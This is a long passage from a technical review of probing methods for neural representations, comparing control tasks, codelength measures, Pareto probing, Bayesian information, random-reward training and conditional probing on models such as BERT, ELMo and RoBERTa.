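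The same happens with a control function that replaces each token's vector with fresh random numbers. The baseline loss is 2 bits for any probe, so the gain is also 2 bits minus the real loss. The two criteria therefore agree under perfect randomization, but only because both reduce to choosing the probe with the lowest real loss. Pimentel and colleagues recommended this from the start, and it requires no control.

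Zhu and Rudzicz write that they drew their control labels and control vectors "from a uniform random sample once before all experiments". They don't specify, in the main text or the appendix, whether they drew one per word type or one per token. The published version links to their code, which should record the choice.

One result suggests that Zhu and Rudzicz may have assigned control labels per token. By both criteria, their best probes on multilingual BERT had a single hidden layer of 40 to 80 units, and probes with no hidden layer did worse. Hewitt and Liang had found that linear probes were by default far more selective than multilayer ones. If Zhu and Rudzicz's selectivity mostly followed accuracy on the real task, a probe with a modest hidden layer could easily score best. But the evidence is weak because they also used a different encoder, tags and training settings.

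### The correlations between the two criteria

Zhu and Rudzicz used English, French and Spanish text from Universal Dependencies, with part-of-speech labels from the software library spaCy. The training sets had between 177,000 and 341,000 tokens. Zhu and Rudzicz tested over 10,000 configurations of probe size, learning rate, weight decay and maximum number of training steps, and averaged four runs of each. For every configuration, they trained one probe on the real task, one on the control task and one on the control function's output.

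They then used Spearman correlations to compare how the criteria rank the configurations. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means neither helps predict the other. The first column of figures compares selectivity, measured in accuracy, with gain, measured in cross-entropy. The other two columns give reference values by comparing each criterion measured in accuracy with the same criterion measured in cross-entropy.

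| Language | Selectivity and gain | Selectivity, accuracy and cross-entropy | Gain, accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 do not support Zhu and Rudzicz's conclusion that the criteria "highly agree". If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations this low mean that the two criteria would rank a random pair of probes the same way about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The published conference version gives the same figures as the preprint, so the low values are not a misprint that was later corrected.

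Their case for high agreement rests on the reference values, which they call "very strong baselines". Selectivity and gain agree about as well as these references, and in Spanish slightly better than both. But the references are themselves close to zero. Switching from accuracy to cross-entropy removes nearly all agreement even within a single criterion, so the low values in the first column may have little to do with the difference between the controls. Such low references are surprising because the sweep included barely trained probes, which should do badly by any of the measures. The paper does not explain why the references are so low.

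The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the equivalence. The proof concerns selectivity and gain when both are measured in cross-entropy. Zhu and Rudzicz recorded both quantities for every configuration but did not report the correlation between them, which would have been the most direct test.

Their plots provide somewhat better evidence of agreement. By both criteria, stopping before 24,000 training steps could produce worse probes, training for longer made little difference, and a small weight decay helped. But the plots show only the best learning rate for each setting, so they can agree even if the full rankings do not. Both criteria also subtract the real task's loss or error rate, so it is unsurprising that undertrained probes score worse on both.

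The two controls may also agree partly because both can require the probe to memorize. If the control function gives each word type a random vector, similar words no longer have similar vectors, so the baseline probe has to memorize each word's usual tag separately. A small probe will be bad at memorizing both these tags and the control task's random labels, which raises both its gain and its selectivity. With fastText vectors as the baseline, the probe has less to memorize, so the two controls should agree less.

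Even so, the two controls can give completely different results. If every word in a language had only one possible tag, context would add no information about the tag, so the true gain would be zero for every encoder. A linear probe and a large multilayer probe would still have very different selectivities under Hewitt and Liang's control task.

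## Measuring how much the probe has to learn

Control tasks and control functions both produce a difference between two final scores, but they don't show how much the probe had to learn to reach either one. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 tried to measure this directly and defined "ease of extraction", which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had said nobody had properly defined.

### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

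Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, because she trained it on the labels he is missing, so the message needs extra bits to make up for this. The total number of bits is the codelength.

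In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, random starting weights and training procedure. She sends a first block of labels without predictions, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the second block. They train a new probe on both blocks, use it for the third, and so on. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the codelength is

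L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 labels, four possible tags and three blocks. Both tasks use the same vectors, but one uses real tags and the other uses tags assigned at random to each word type.

| Block | Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Real tags: bits per label | Real tags: total bits | Random tags: bits per label | Random tags: total bits |
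|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.8 | 540 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 0.5 | 300 | 1.2 | 720 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 800 | | 1,460 |

Suppose probes trained on all 1,000 labels are equally accurate on both tasks. Accuracy then doesn't distinguish the tasks, but the random tags take 660 more bits to send because the probe needed more examples to learn them. Sending every label without predictions would take 2,000 bits, so the probe compresses the real tags by a factor of 2.5 and the random ones by about 1.4.

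The variational code charges for the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior, a probability distribution α over the probe's possible weights. Training produces another distribution, β, which describes how precisely each weight has to be set. The codelength is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + the probe's total loss in bits, averaged over β.

The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to send the probe. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can stay close to the prior, so it takes few bits to send. Training minimizes the whole sum, and Voita and Titov's version also removes hidden units that add more bits to the sum than they save.

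Voita and Titov argue that earlier researchers had been manually controlling the same factors that contribute to code length. Hewitt and Liang made the probe smaller, which corresponds to the bits needed to transmit the weights in the variational code. Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on fewer labels, which corresponds to the bits needed to transmit the early blocks in the online code.

### Codelengths for real and random tags

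Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for control tags. The online codelengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 kilobits for control tags.

On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). Yet the control labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is wrong. But the control labels don't depend on context, so we should expect the probe to be more accurate on them with these vectors.

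Codelength is longer for random labels because it includes the bits needed to memorize them. The random label of each new word type takes several bits to encode at least once, however good the vectors are, while the word's real tag can often be predicted from similar words.

The variational code gave similar results and also showed how large a probe each task needed. On the first contextual layer, training reduced the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control tags. Hewitt and Liang had to find suitable sizes by trying different probes.

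Voita and Titov tested ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,000 units. On the word vectors, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the control task than on the real tags, but codelength was longer for the control task with all ten. Codelength is more stable in this sense, and an experimenter can use it to see that the control task is harder to learn without tuning the probe. How much harder still depends on the probe. On the first contextual layer, the real tags took between 87 and 96 kilobits and the control tags between 477 and 790. The gap ranged from 389 to 700 kilobits and was largest for the smallest probes. Accuracy on the real tags was about as stable as their codelength, ranging only from 97.5% to 97.8%.

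### Codelengths for trained and random encoders

Voita and Titov also used seven edge-probing tasks to compare ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The table gives accuracy in per cent and online codelength in kilobits for the first contextual layer, along with the codelength for the word vectors alone.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Codelength, trained | Codelength, random | Codelength, word vectors |
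|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency label | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Type of name | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |
| Relation between nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

For parts of speech, the probe is only 2.1 points less accurate with the random encoder than with the trained one, but its codelength is 53% longer. Much of this contrast arises because accuracy is compared as a difference and codelength as a ratio. The probe's error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2% with the trained encoder to 4.3% with the random one. The ratio of codelengths is clearly larger than the ratio of error rates in only two of the seven tasks, phrase types and noun relations.

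The two codes also rank trained and random weights differently in one case, ELMo's second layer on coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The variational code is slightly longer with trained weights (56.8 kilobits) than with random ones (54.3), but the online code is shorter with trained weights (55 kilobits against 65).

The case for codelength is therefore stronger for control tasks than for random encoders, because codelength can reverse the ranking by accuracy on control tasks. With random encoders, the two measures mostly give the same result.

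### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Codelength combines a probe's errors and its complexity in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the relative weight of the two depends on the prior, so a researcher could choose a prior that makes a favoured probe count as simple. The objection applies mainly to the variational code. They acknowledge in a footnote that the online code can compare probes of any kind, since it uses only their predictions.

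Pimentel and two of his coauthors, who had earlier recommended using the most accurate probe, now argue that choosing probes only for accuracy is no different from ordinary research on building better taggers. But choosing only for simplicity would make one-hot vectors seem to encode grammar better than BERT. The most useful clue to a word's part of speech is usually which word it is, and a one-hot vector gives a linear probe exactly that information.

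Their solution is to plot many probes by accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose that complexity runs from 0 to 1 and three probes have these values:

- complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6;
- complexity 0.5 and accuracy 0.8;
- complexity 0.7 and accuracy 0.75.

The probe with complexity 0.7 is not Pareto optimal, because the one with complexity 0.5 is simpler and more accurate. The other two probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. A representation has a large hypervolume if simple probes on it are already accurate. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise showing the whole curve as well, since the hypervolume again reduces it to one number.

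A linear probe's complexity can be measured by the rank or the nuclear norm of its weight matrix W. The rank is the number of independent directions in the vector that the probe can use. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values and roughly measures its size. Adding a penalty λ‖W‖ to the training loss limits the norm, and varying λ changes how strong that limit is. A multilayer probe's complexity can be measured by shuffling the labels among individual tokens, retraining the probe, and taking its accuracy on the training data. A further version also shuffles the words in the text, so that the probe cannot use sentence structure to help it memorize the labels.

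### Results that depend on the complexity measure

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained 50 probes per complexity measure for each representation and task in five languages. The table gives hypervolumes for part-of-speech tagging with multilingual BERT and fastText.

| Language | Norm: BERT | Norm: fastText | Rank: BERT | Rank: fastText | Shuffled labels: BERT | Shuffled labels: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
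| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The same representation scores best on all three measures only in English (BERT) and Turkish (fastText). In Finnish, fastText leads by 0.04 under the norm but trails by 0.02 under the rank. The paper emphasizes that under the norm, one-hot and fastText vectors together outperform BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. It describes the choice of complexity measure as an open problem.

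The measures also favor some representations over others. If we multiply all the vectors by ten, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which lowers its norm even though the vectors encode the same information. The one-hot vectors had a further advantage because they, unlike the other representations, could be adjusted while the probe was trained. The vectors could then hold some of what the probe learned, which a penalty on W does not count.

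Shuffled labels favour fastText for a different reason. All tokens of "the" have the same fastText vector, so no probe can memorize different random labels for them. Every probe on fastText therefore looks simpler than it would on BERT, whose vectors differ between tokens of the same word.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blame the small differences mostly on the tasks. A dictionary that returns each word's most common tag in the training data already gets 86% of English parts of speech right. They recommend dependency parsing, where the probe has to find every word's parent. They used a standard parser but removed the part that reads the sentence, so that information about context had to come from the vectors. When they measured complexity by how well the probe could memorize shuffled parents, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT's was also higher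 in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly lower in Marathi (0.25 compared with 0.27). Since memorizing is harder on fastText vectors, BERT's higher scores in the other four languages are unlikely to come from the complexity measure.

### Information for a learner with limited data

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell moved the limit from the probe to its knowledge of the task. They define information for a learner that starts with a prior, sees a labelled dataset d, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its Bayesian mutual information is

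I(R → T | d) = H(T | d) − H(T | R, d).

Each H is the learner's cross-entropy on new tokens after training on d. The first H is for predictions based only on how often each tag occurs, and the second is for predictions that also use the vector. Both are averaged over the true frequencies of tags and vectors, so the learner's predictions lower the cross-entropy only if they are accurate.

Bayesian mutual information can therefore be negative. Suppose a vector has two equally common values, unrelated to whether a word is a noun or a verb. A learner that has seen no data believes that a word with the first value is a noun with probability 2/3, and that a word with the second is a verb with probability 2/3. Without the vector, it gives each tag a probability of 1/2, for a cross-entropy of 1 bit. With the vector, it gives the correct tag a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 half the time,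 for a cross-entropy of about 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is the difference, about −0.085 bits.

Processing can also add information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for ordinary mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell prove this with a case in which a label's probability depends on how far a count is above or below its average. A learner that doesn't know the average has to estimate it from examples. Subtracting the average beforehand removes that need and improves the learner's predictions. The subtraction is reversible, so it doesn't change the ordinary mutual information.

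Subtracting the average requires knowing it, so the processing supplies information that the learner lacks. A pretrained encoder plausibly helps a probe in the same way. Its weights contain regularities learned from a huge amount of text, and it uses them to rearrange the information in the sentence before the probe receives it.

### How this changes the earlier position

In 2020, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concluded from a proof that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and Cotterell do not withdraw the proof, but they write that the earlier analysis did not adequately account for the data a probe has seen and covered only the case of unlimited data. They say pretrained encoders would be pointless in that case.

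Under the new definition, the old result describes the end of a learning curve. If the learner's probe family contains the true probabilities, its information approaches the mutual information as the dataset grows. Otherwise it approaches V-information, the most that the chosen family can extract. Pimentel and Cotterell want to know how fast the curve rises, because two representations can differ in how easy they make a task to learn even when their curves end at the same point.

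Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using from one example to the whole treebank. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made parts of speech easier to extract than BERT or RoBERTa. Random word vectors gave much less information than fastText at first but nearly as much with enough data, as the theory predicts for vectors that both identify the word type. On English dependency labels, the BERT-like models had negative information when examples were few, while fastText's was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting. A probe with a weak prior can find accidental patterns in a long vector when it has seen only a few examples.

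They also reject *Pareto Probing*'s call for harder tasks. Part-of-speech tagging is hard enough if the probe has few examples, so they attribute the flat curves in that paper to its measure of complexity.

The experiments only approximate the Bayesian definition. A full Bayesian learner would average over all plausible weights, which is too difficult for a multilayer probe, so they trained ordinary probes with a penalty on large weights and used the single best set. The definition allows any prior, and they chose one under which the vectors initially make no difference, because a researcher has no reason to favour a particular representation in advance. This is a reasonable default, but another prior would change the early part of the curve, where the differences between representations are largest.

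### What a codelength means without a reference value

If Alice and Bob retrain their probe after every label, the expected number of bits that the vectors save is the sum of the Bayesian mutual information at every dataset size. Sending the next label takes an expected H(T | R, d) bits, which is the learner's current cross-entropy, and the codelength is the sum of these over all labels. A code that learned only the tag frequencies would take an expected H(T | d) bits per label. The difference between the two is the Bayesian mutual information at that dataset size.

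Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure partly because codelength grows without limit as the dataset does. Dividing by the number of labels would solve this, but the result would still depend on how much data the researcher uses. With unlimited data, the early labels, which take many bits to send, would make up a negligible share of the total, and the codelength per label would approach that of the best probe in the family. Both measures therefore give better scores for easy extraction only if the researcher uses a finite dataset.

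A codelength also means little by itself, because it depends on the number of labels. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first contextual layer needed 192 kilobits for the OntoNotes part-of-speech labels and 8.8 kilobits for the noun relations. But OntoNotes has 2,070,382 training labels and the relations dataset has 6,851, so the part-of-speech labels took about 0.09 bits each and the relations about 1.3.

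Voita and Titov report how much shorter each code is than one that gives all labels equal probability. That reference corrects for the size of the dataset and the number of labels, but it can make compression look impressive when the labels are uneven. If 80% of the examples in a two-label task have the same label, a code based only on this frequency needs 0.72 bits per label instead of 1, without using any vectors. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure the reduction from the length of such a frequency-based code. Neither reference shows whether the encoder or its input made the task easy, so Voita and Titov still compare with random encoders and control tasks. Counting what the probe has to learn makes those comparisons less sensitive to the choice of probe, but it does not replace them.

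### Projections that nobody fits to the property

All these measures let the probe learn from correct labels and then account for the learning. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, remove the learning instead. They draw a random direction a, keep it fixed while a network trains, and compute

q(x) = a · h(x),

a single number for each input x with vector h(x). They then check how strongly this number correlates with a property. They need the property's true values for the correlation, but they do not adjust the direction to fit them. If the correlation rises during training, the network must have changed, because the direction has not.

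They tested 256 directions on networks for three image tasks: estimating which way surfaces face, classifying images, and filling in a missing part of an image. The property was how difficult each example would eventually be, measured by the fully trained network's error on it. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe to the same property at each stage. The table gives squared correlations, averaged over five networks, before and after training.

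| Task | Fixed, before | Fixed, after | Fitted, before | Fitted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Classification | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.189 |
| Filling in images | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.201 |

Training the classifier made difficulty much easier for a fitted probe to predict but hardly changed how strongly difficulty correlated with the fixed directions. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk conclude that the two methods measure different properties of a representation.

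The low values are partly due to geometry, because the classifier's vectors have 192 entries. Suppose the vectors varied equally in all directions. A property that a linear probe predicted with a squared correlation of 0.189 would then have an average squared correlation of 0.189 / 192, or about 0.001, with a random direction. The fixed directions score higher mainly when the property lies along directions in which the vectors vary a lot. A score near zero is therefore not evidence that the property is missing or hard to learn.

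One of their other measures is fitted on a separate set of labelled examples to learn which difficulty goes with which range of q. The direction stays fixed, but this measure does use labels.

### Training a language model with random rewards

*Probe with Participation Trophies* trains the model without using the correct answers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to a question and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Rewards normally go to correct responses, but here a fair coin toss decides whether each response is rewarded. The paper proves that such rewards carry no information about correctness. If different answers counted as correct, the same coin tosses would lead to exactly the same training. So if the model improves, it can't be because the rewards taught it the answers. This rules out the paper's version of Hewitt and Liang's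 worry that the probe has learned the task.

The main experiment uses checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Each checkpoint got 500 steps of reinforcement learning on artificial arithmetic problems, with four runs using correct rewards and eight using random ones. The table shows mean accuracy gains, in percentage points, for three checkpoints. Mid-training is a later stage that uses more carefully selected text.

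| Checkpoint | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | not given | 26.8 |

The paper calls these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). Accuracy started at 13.5%, and the gain of 26.8 points at the last checkpoint came almost entirely from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged about 22% or less.

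The large gains also did not last. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three, so "autodidactic" fits a few checkpoints better than it fits a stage of development.

A second experiment tested whether later checkpoints improve more only because they generate better responses. It trained the last checkpoint of pre-training and the first of mid-training on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On responses from the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The gain therefore depends on the starting model as well as the responses.

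The mean gains are the relevant evidence because the paper's definition uses expected performance and requires all selection to be independent of correctness. The best runs show a much larger difference. In the first of these comparisons, the later checkpoint's best run reached 80.0%, against 9.5% for the earlier one. But choosing the best run requires checking the answers, which brings back the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude.

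The questions also supply information. Another test in the paper replaced each arithmetic problem with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem was kept, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. When rewards are random, the model can't learn correct answers from them, but it can still respond to a description of the task.

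The paper measures what it calls reachability, the performance a model can attain with a given kind and amount of further training. Ordinary probing keeps the encoder frozen, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model, so a gain does not show that a vector from the original checkpoint already encoded the answer or that a probe could have read it. The paper also allows that the mechanism may be superficial, and that the model may only be learning to be more reliable at producing correct responses it could already generate.

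## Conditional probing

Even with codelengths or Pareto curves, a researcher scores the representation and the baseline separately and then compares the results. Hewitt and colleagues call the simplest version baselined probing, in which a researcher trains one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracts the baseline's score from the representation's. They argue that this method can hide the information the researcher is looking for, and they propose conditional probing instead.

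### How a useful representation can get a negative score

Suppose 1,000 tokens each have one of two equally common tags. For 900 of them, the word's identity determines the tag. The other 100 are ambiguous words such as "blind". An encoder's vectors determine the tag for these 100 tokens but contain no information about the tags of the other 900.

A probe that receives only the word's identity gets 900 tokens right and guesses on the other 100, getting half of them right. A probe that receives only the encoder's vectors gets 100 right and half of the other 900. A probe that receives both makes no mistakes. The table gives each probe's accuracy, the average remaining uncertainty about the tag, and the information its input provides, which is 1 bit minus that uncertainty.

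| Probe's input | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 95% | 0.1 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Representation | 55% | 0.9 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Both | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Baselined probing scores the representation at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, or −40 points of accuracy. Conditional probing measures how much the representation adds to the word's identity, which is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 bits, or 5 points. This is the most any representation could add, since the word's identity left only 0.1 bits of uncertainty.

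Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues avoid this problem in theory because they compute their baseline from the representation itself. But they estimate the gain by training two separate probes, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that this is the same procedure as baselined probing. That is why their estimate for Turkish parts of speech could be negative. If the probe on BERT's vectors had also received the fastText vectors, it could have matched the fastText probe by using only those, so the estimate should not have fallen much below zero.

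### Two probes that both receive the baseline

Let B be the baseline vector for a token and R the representation. The experimenter joins them into one vector, [B; R], and trains a probe on it. A second probe receives [B; 0], with zeros in place of R. The conditional score is the first probe's performance minus the second's.

A linear probe on the joined vector computes softmax(W₁B + W₂R + b), so it can use both B and R. In the second probe, W₂ multiplies only zeros and has no effect. The zeros keep the input the same length. Any other constant would work, and so would training the second probe on B alone.

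In the example above, let the word's identity and the representation each be a single number: +1 for one tag, −1 for the other, and 0 when it does not determine the tag. A linear probe then only has to add the two numbers. Because both probes receive B, the representation gets no credit for information that B already supplies and no penalty for lacking it.

### Information that a probe family can use

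Hewitt and colleagues base the method on the theory of usable information by Xu, Zhao and colleagues. The researcher first specifies a probe family V, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of the tag T given the representation R is the lowest average loss that probes in V can reach or approach:

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f(T | R)], taken over all probes f in V.

H_V(T) is the same quantity for probes that receive only a constant. V-information is the reduction in V-entropy from seeing the representation:

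I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

Xu and colleagues had defined V-information for a single input. Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several inputs so that they could define conditional V-information:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

If V contains every possible function, these quantities become ordinary entropy and mutual information. If the representation also determines the word type, conditional V-information with the word type as the baseline equals the gain that Pimentel and colleagues defined.

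The theory's main requirement is that probes in the family can ignore any of their inputs. A linear probe can do so by setting the input's weights to zero. A network whose first layer is random and frozen cannot, because that layer mixes all the inputs before they reach the trainable part. The requirement guarantees that conditional V-information is never negative, since a probe given both the baseline and the representation can ignore the representation and match the baseline probe. Estimates can still be negative, because training on limited data may not find the best probe in the family.

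Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when a network processes its input. Suppose a vector consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the property being probed is whether they are equal. The vector determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can only form a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and no weighted sum does better than guessing, so the V-information is 0 bits.

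Now suppose a network layer adds a third number, the product x₁x₂. The product is +1 if the two numbers are equal and −1 if they differ, so a linear probe can read off the answer, and the V-information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information stays at 1 bit, because a reader with unlimited computing power could already compute the product from x₁ and x₂. An encoder can make information usable to a probe in a similar way on a much larger scale.

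Conditional probing counts a representation as encoding a property if it adds information about the property that a probe in V can use and could not get from B. The result therefore depends on both B and V. It doesn't depend on how many labelled examples the probe needs, because V-information is defined by the best probe in the family, however hard that probe is to find. Researchers who also want to measure that difficulty can combine conditional probing with codelength, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest.

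### What RoBERTa's layers add to its word vectors

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on the base version of RoBERTa, which has an initial layer of word vectors (layer 0) and twelve contextual layers. They always used layer 0 as the baseline. They used linear probes to predict dependency labels, named entities and 17 coarse parts of speech in OntoNotes, and whether film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank were positive or negative. For sentiment, the probe received the average of all the vectors in the sentence.

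The table shows the gain over layer 0 in bits, calculated from the losses they report.

| Property | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Baselined | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.175 |
| Part of speech | Conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | Baselined | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.722 |
| Dependency label | Conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.784 |
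| Named entity | Baselined | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| Named entity | Conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | Baselined | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Sentiment | Conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

For parts of speech, the baselined gain falls by 0.044 bits between layers 4 and 12, which suggests that RoBERTa gradually loses this information. The conditional gain falls by only 0.007 bits, so most of what the later layers lose was already available in the word vectors, and the later layers keep almost all of what the middle layers added from context.

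A likely reason is that the word itself is harder to identify from later layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word from its own vector in BERT. Accuracy was highest on layer 0 and fell steadily up to layer 11. If RoBERTa behaves similarly, a probe on one of its later layers may detect that the context requires a noun but identify the word itself less reliably.

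Conditioning removes only about a quarter of the decline from layer 4 to layer 12 on dependency labels, and it hardly changes the pattern for entities and sentiment. Sentiment peaks at layer 7 under both methods and then drops by more than 0.1 bits, so the last layers lose usable information about sentiment that the word vectors cannot replace.

The effect on parts of speech is clear in bits but small in accuracy. Adding the word vectors raised the probe's accuracy from 97.6% to 97.7% on layer 4 and from 96.9% to 97.5% on layer 12. Hewitt and colleagues give no error margins, but one of their sentiment results gives a rough idea of the noise. Adding layer 0 to layer 4 raised the sentiment loss from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, although an extra input cannot raise the true V-entropy. Differences of a few thousandths of a bit therefore mean little. The conditional gain for parts of speech is much larger,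 staying between 0.224 and 0.227 bits from layer 3 to layer 11.

### What a one-word baseline leaves out

RoBERTa's layer 0 represents each word without its neighbours, so any information about them in a later layer counts as an addition. Kunz and Kuhlmann found a great deal of such information in BERT's vectors. They trained probes with 64 hidden units to identify nearby words from a single vector, choosing among 8,282 word types. The probes identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time from layer 3, and the previous word 51.2% of the time from layer 2. For words two places away, the best result was 24.2%. From layer 0, no probe for a neighbouring word scored above about 12%.

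Counting only exact matches probably understates the information a probe can use. A probe that predicts "could" when the word is "can" is wrong about the word, but its prediction still indicates that a verb is likely to follow.

These results led Kunz and Kuhlmann to propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe may learn its task using only the identities of the neighbouring words. For instance, if the vector for "blind" contains a trace of "can", the probe can use that trace to learn the tag from its labels, as it can with an untrained LSTM. Conditional probing with a one-word baseline would still give the encoder a positive score, because the trace of "can" is usable and missing from the baseline. An encoder could therefore get a positive score by storing context without analysing any grammar.

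Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that the usual baselines cannot rule out a probe that relies on neighbouring words. Random word vectors, control tasks and uncontextualized word vectors don't test for this. An untrained encoder does include context, but a trained one may store the same context in a form the probe can use more easily, so its higher score need not come from syntax.

Zhang and Bowman's experiments count against this last possibility for LSTMs, since their probes identified nearby words more accurately from an untrained LSTM than from any trained one. BERT may be different, because it is trained to fill in hidden words from their context, which Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect encourages it to memorize neighbouring words. Probes also identified the next word more accurately from BERT (62.3%) than from ELMo's best layer (43.7%).

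Conditional probing allows a partial remedy, which is to put the neighbours in the baseline:

B = [vector of the previous word; vector of the word; vector of the next word].

If the representation only copies these vectors, a linear probe gains nothing from it. The probe can gain only if the encoder has combined the three words in a way the probe cannot, or has added information from words further away. Widening the baseline to the whole sentence removes the second possibility, but the result then depends on V. With an unlimited V, the representation can add nothing, because the encoder computes it from the sentence. With linear probes, any gain measures how much easier the encoder has made the property for a linear probe to extract, though the encoder's computation need not resemble a linguist's analysis.

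A positive conditional score also does not show that the representation gained the property through training. An untrained encoder supplies context too, so it should add something to a one-word baseline. Hewitt and colleagues did not test an untrained RoBERTa. An experimenter could give an untrained copy the trained word vectors and compare its conditional score with the trained encoder's, or add the untrained copy's vectors to the baseline and measure what the trained encoder contributes beyond them.

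### Baselines chosen for the question

The baseline in this method does not have to be a layer of the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a similar baseline, which it calls a floor. The researcher chooses what information the floor contains based on the scientific question, and declares that choice. The paper pairs the floor with a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict the property.

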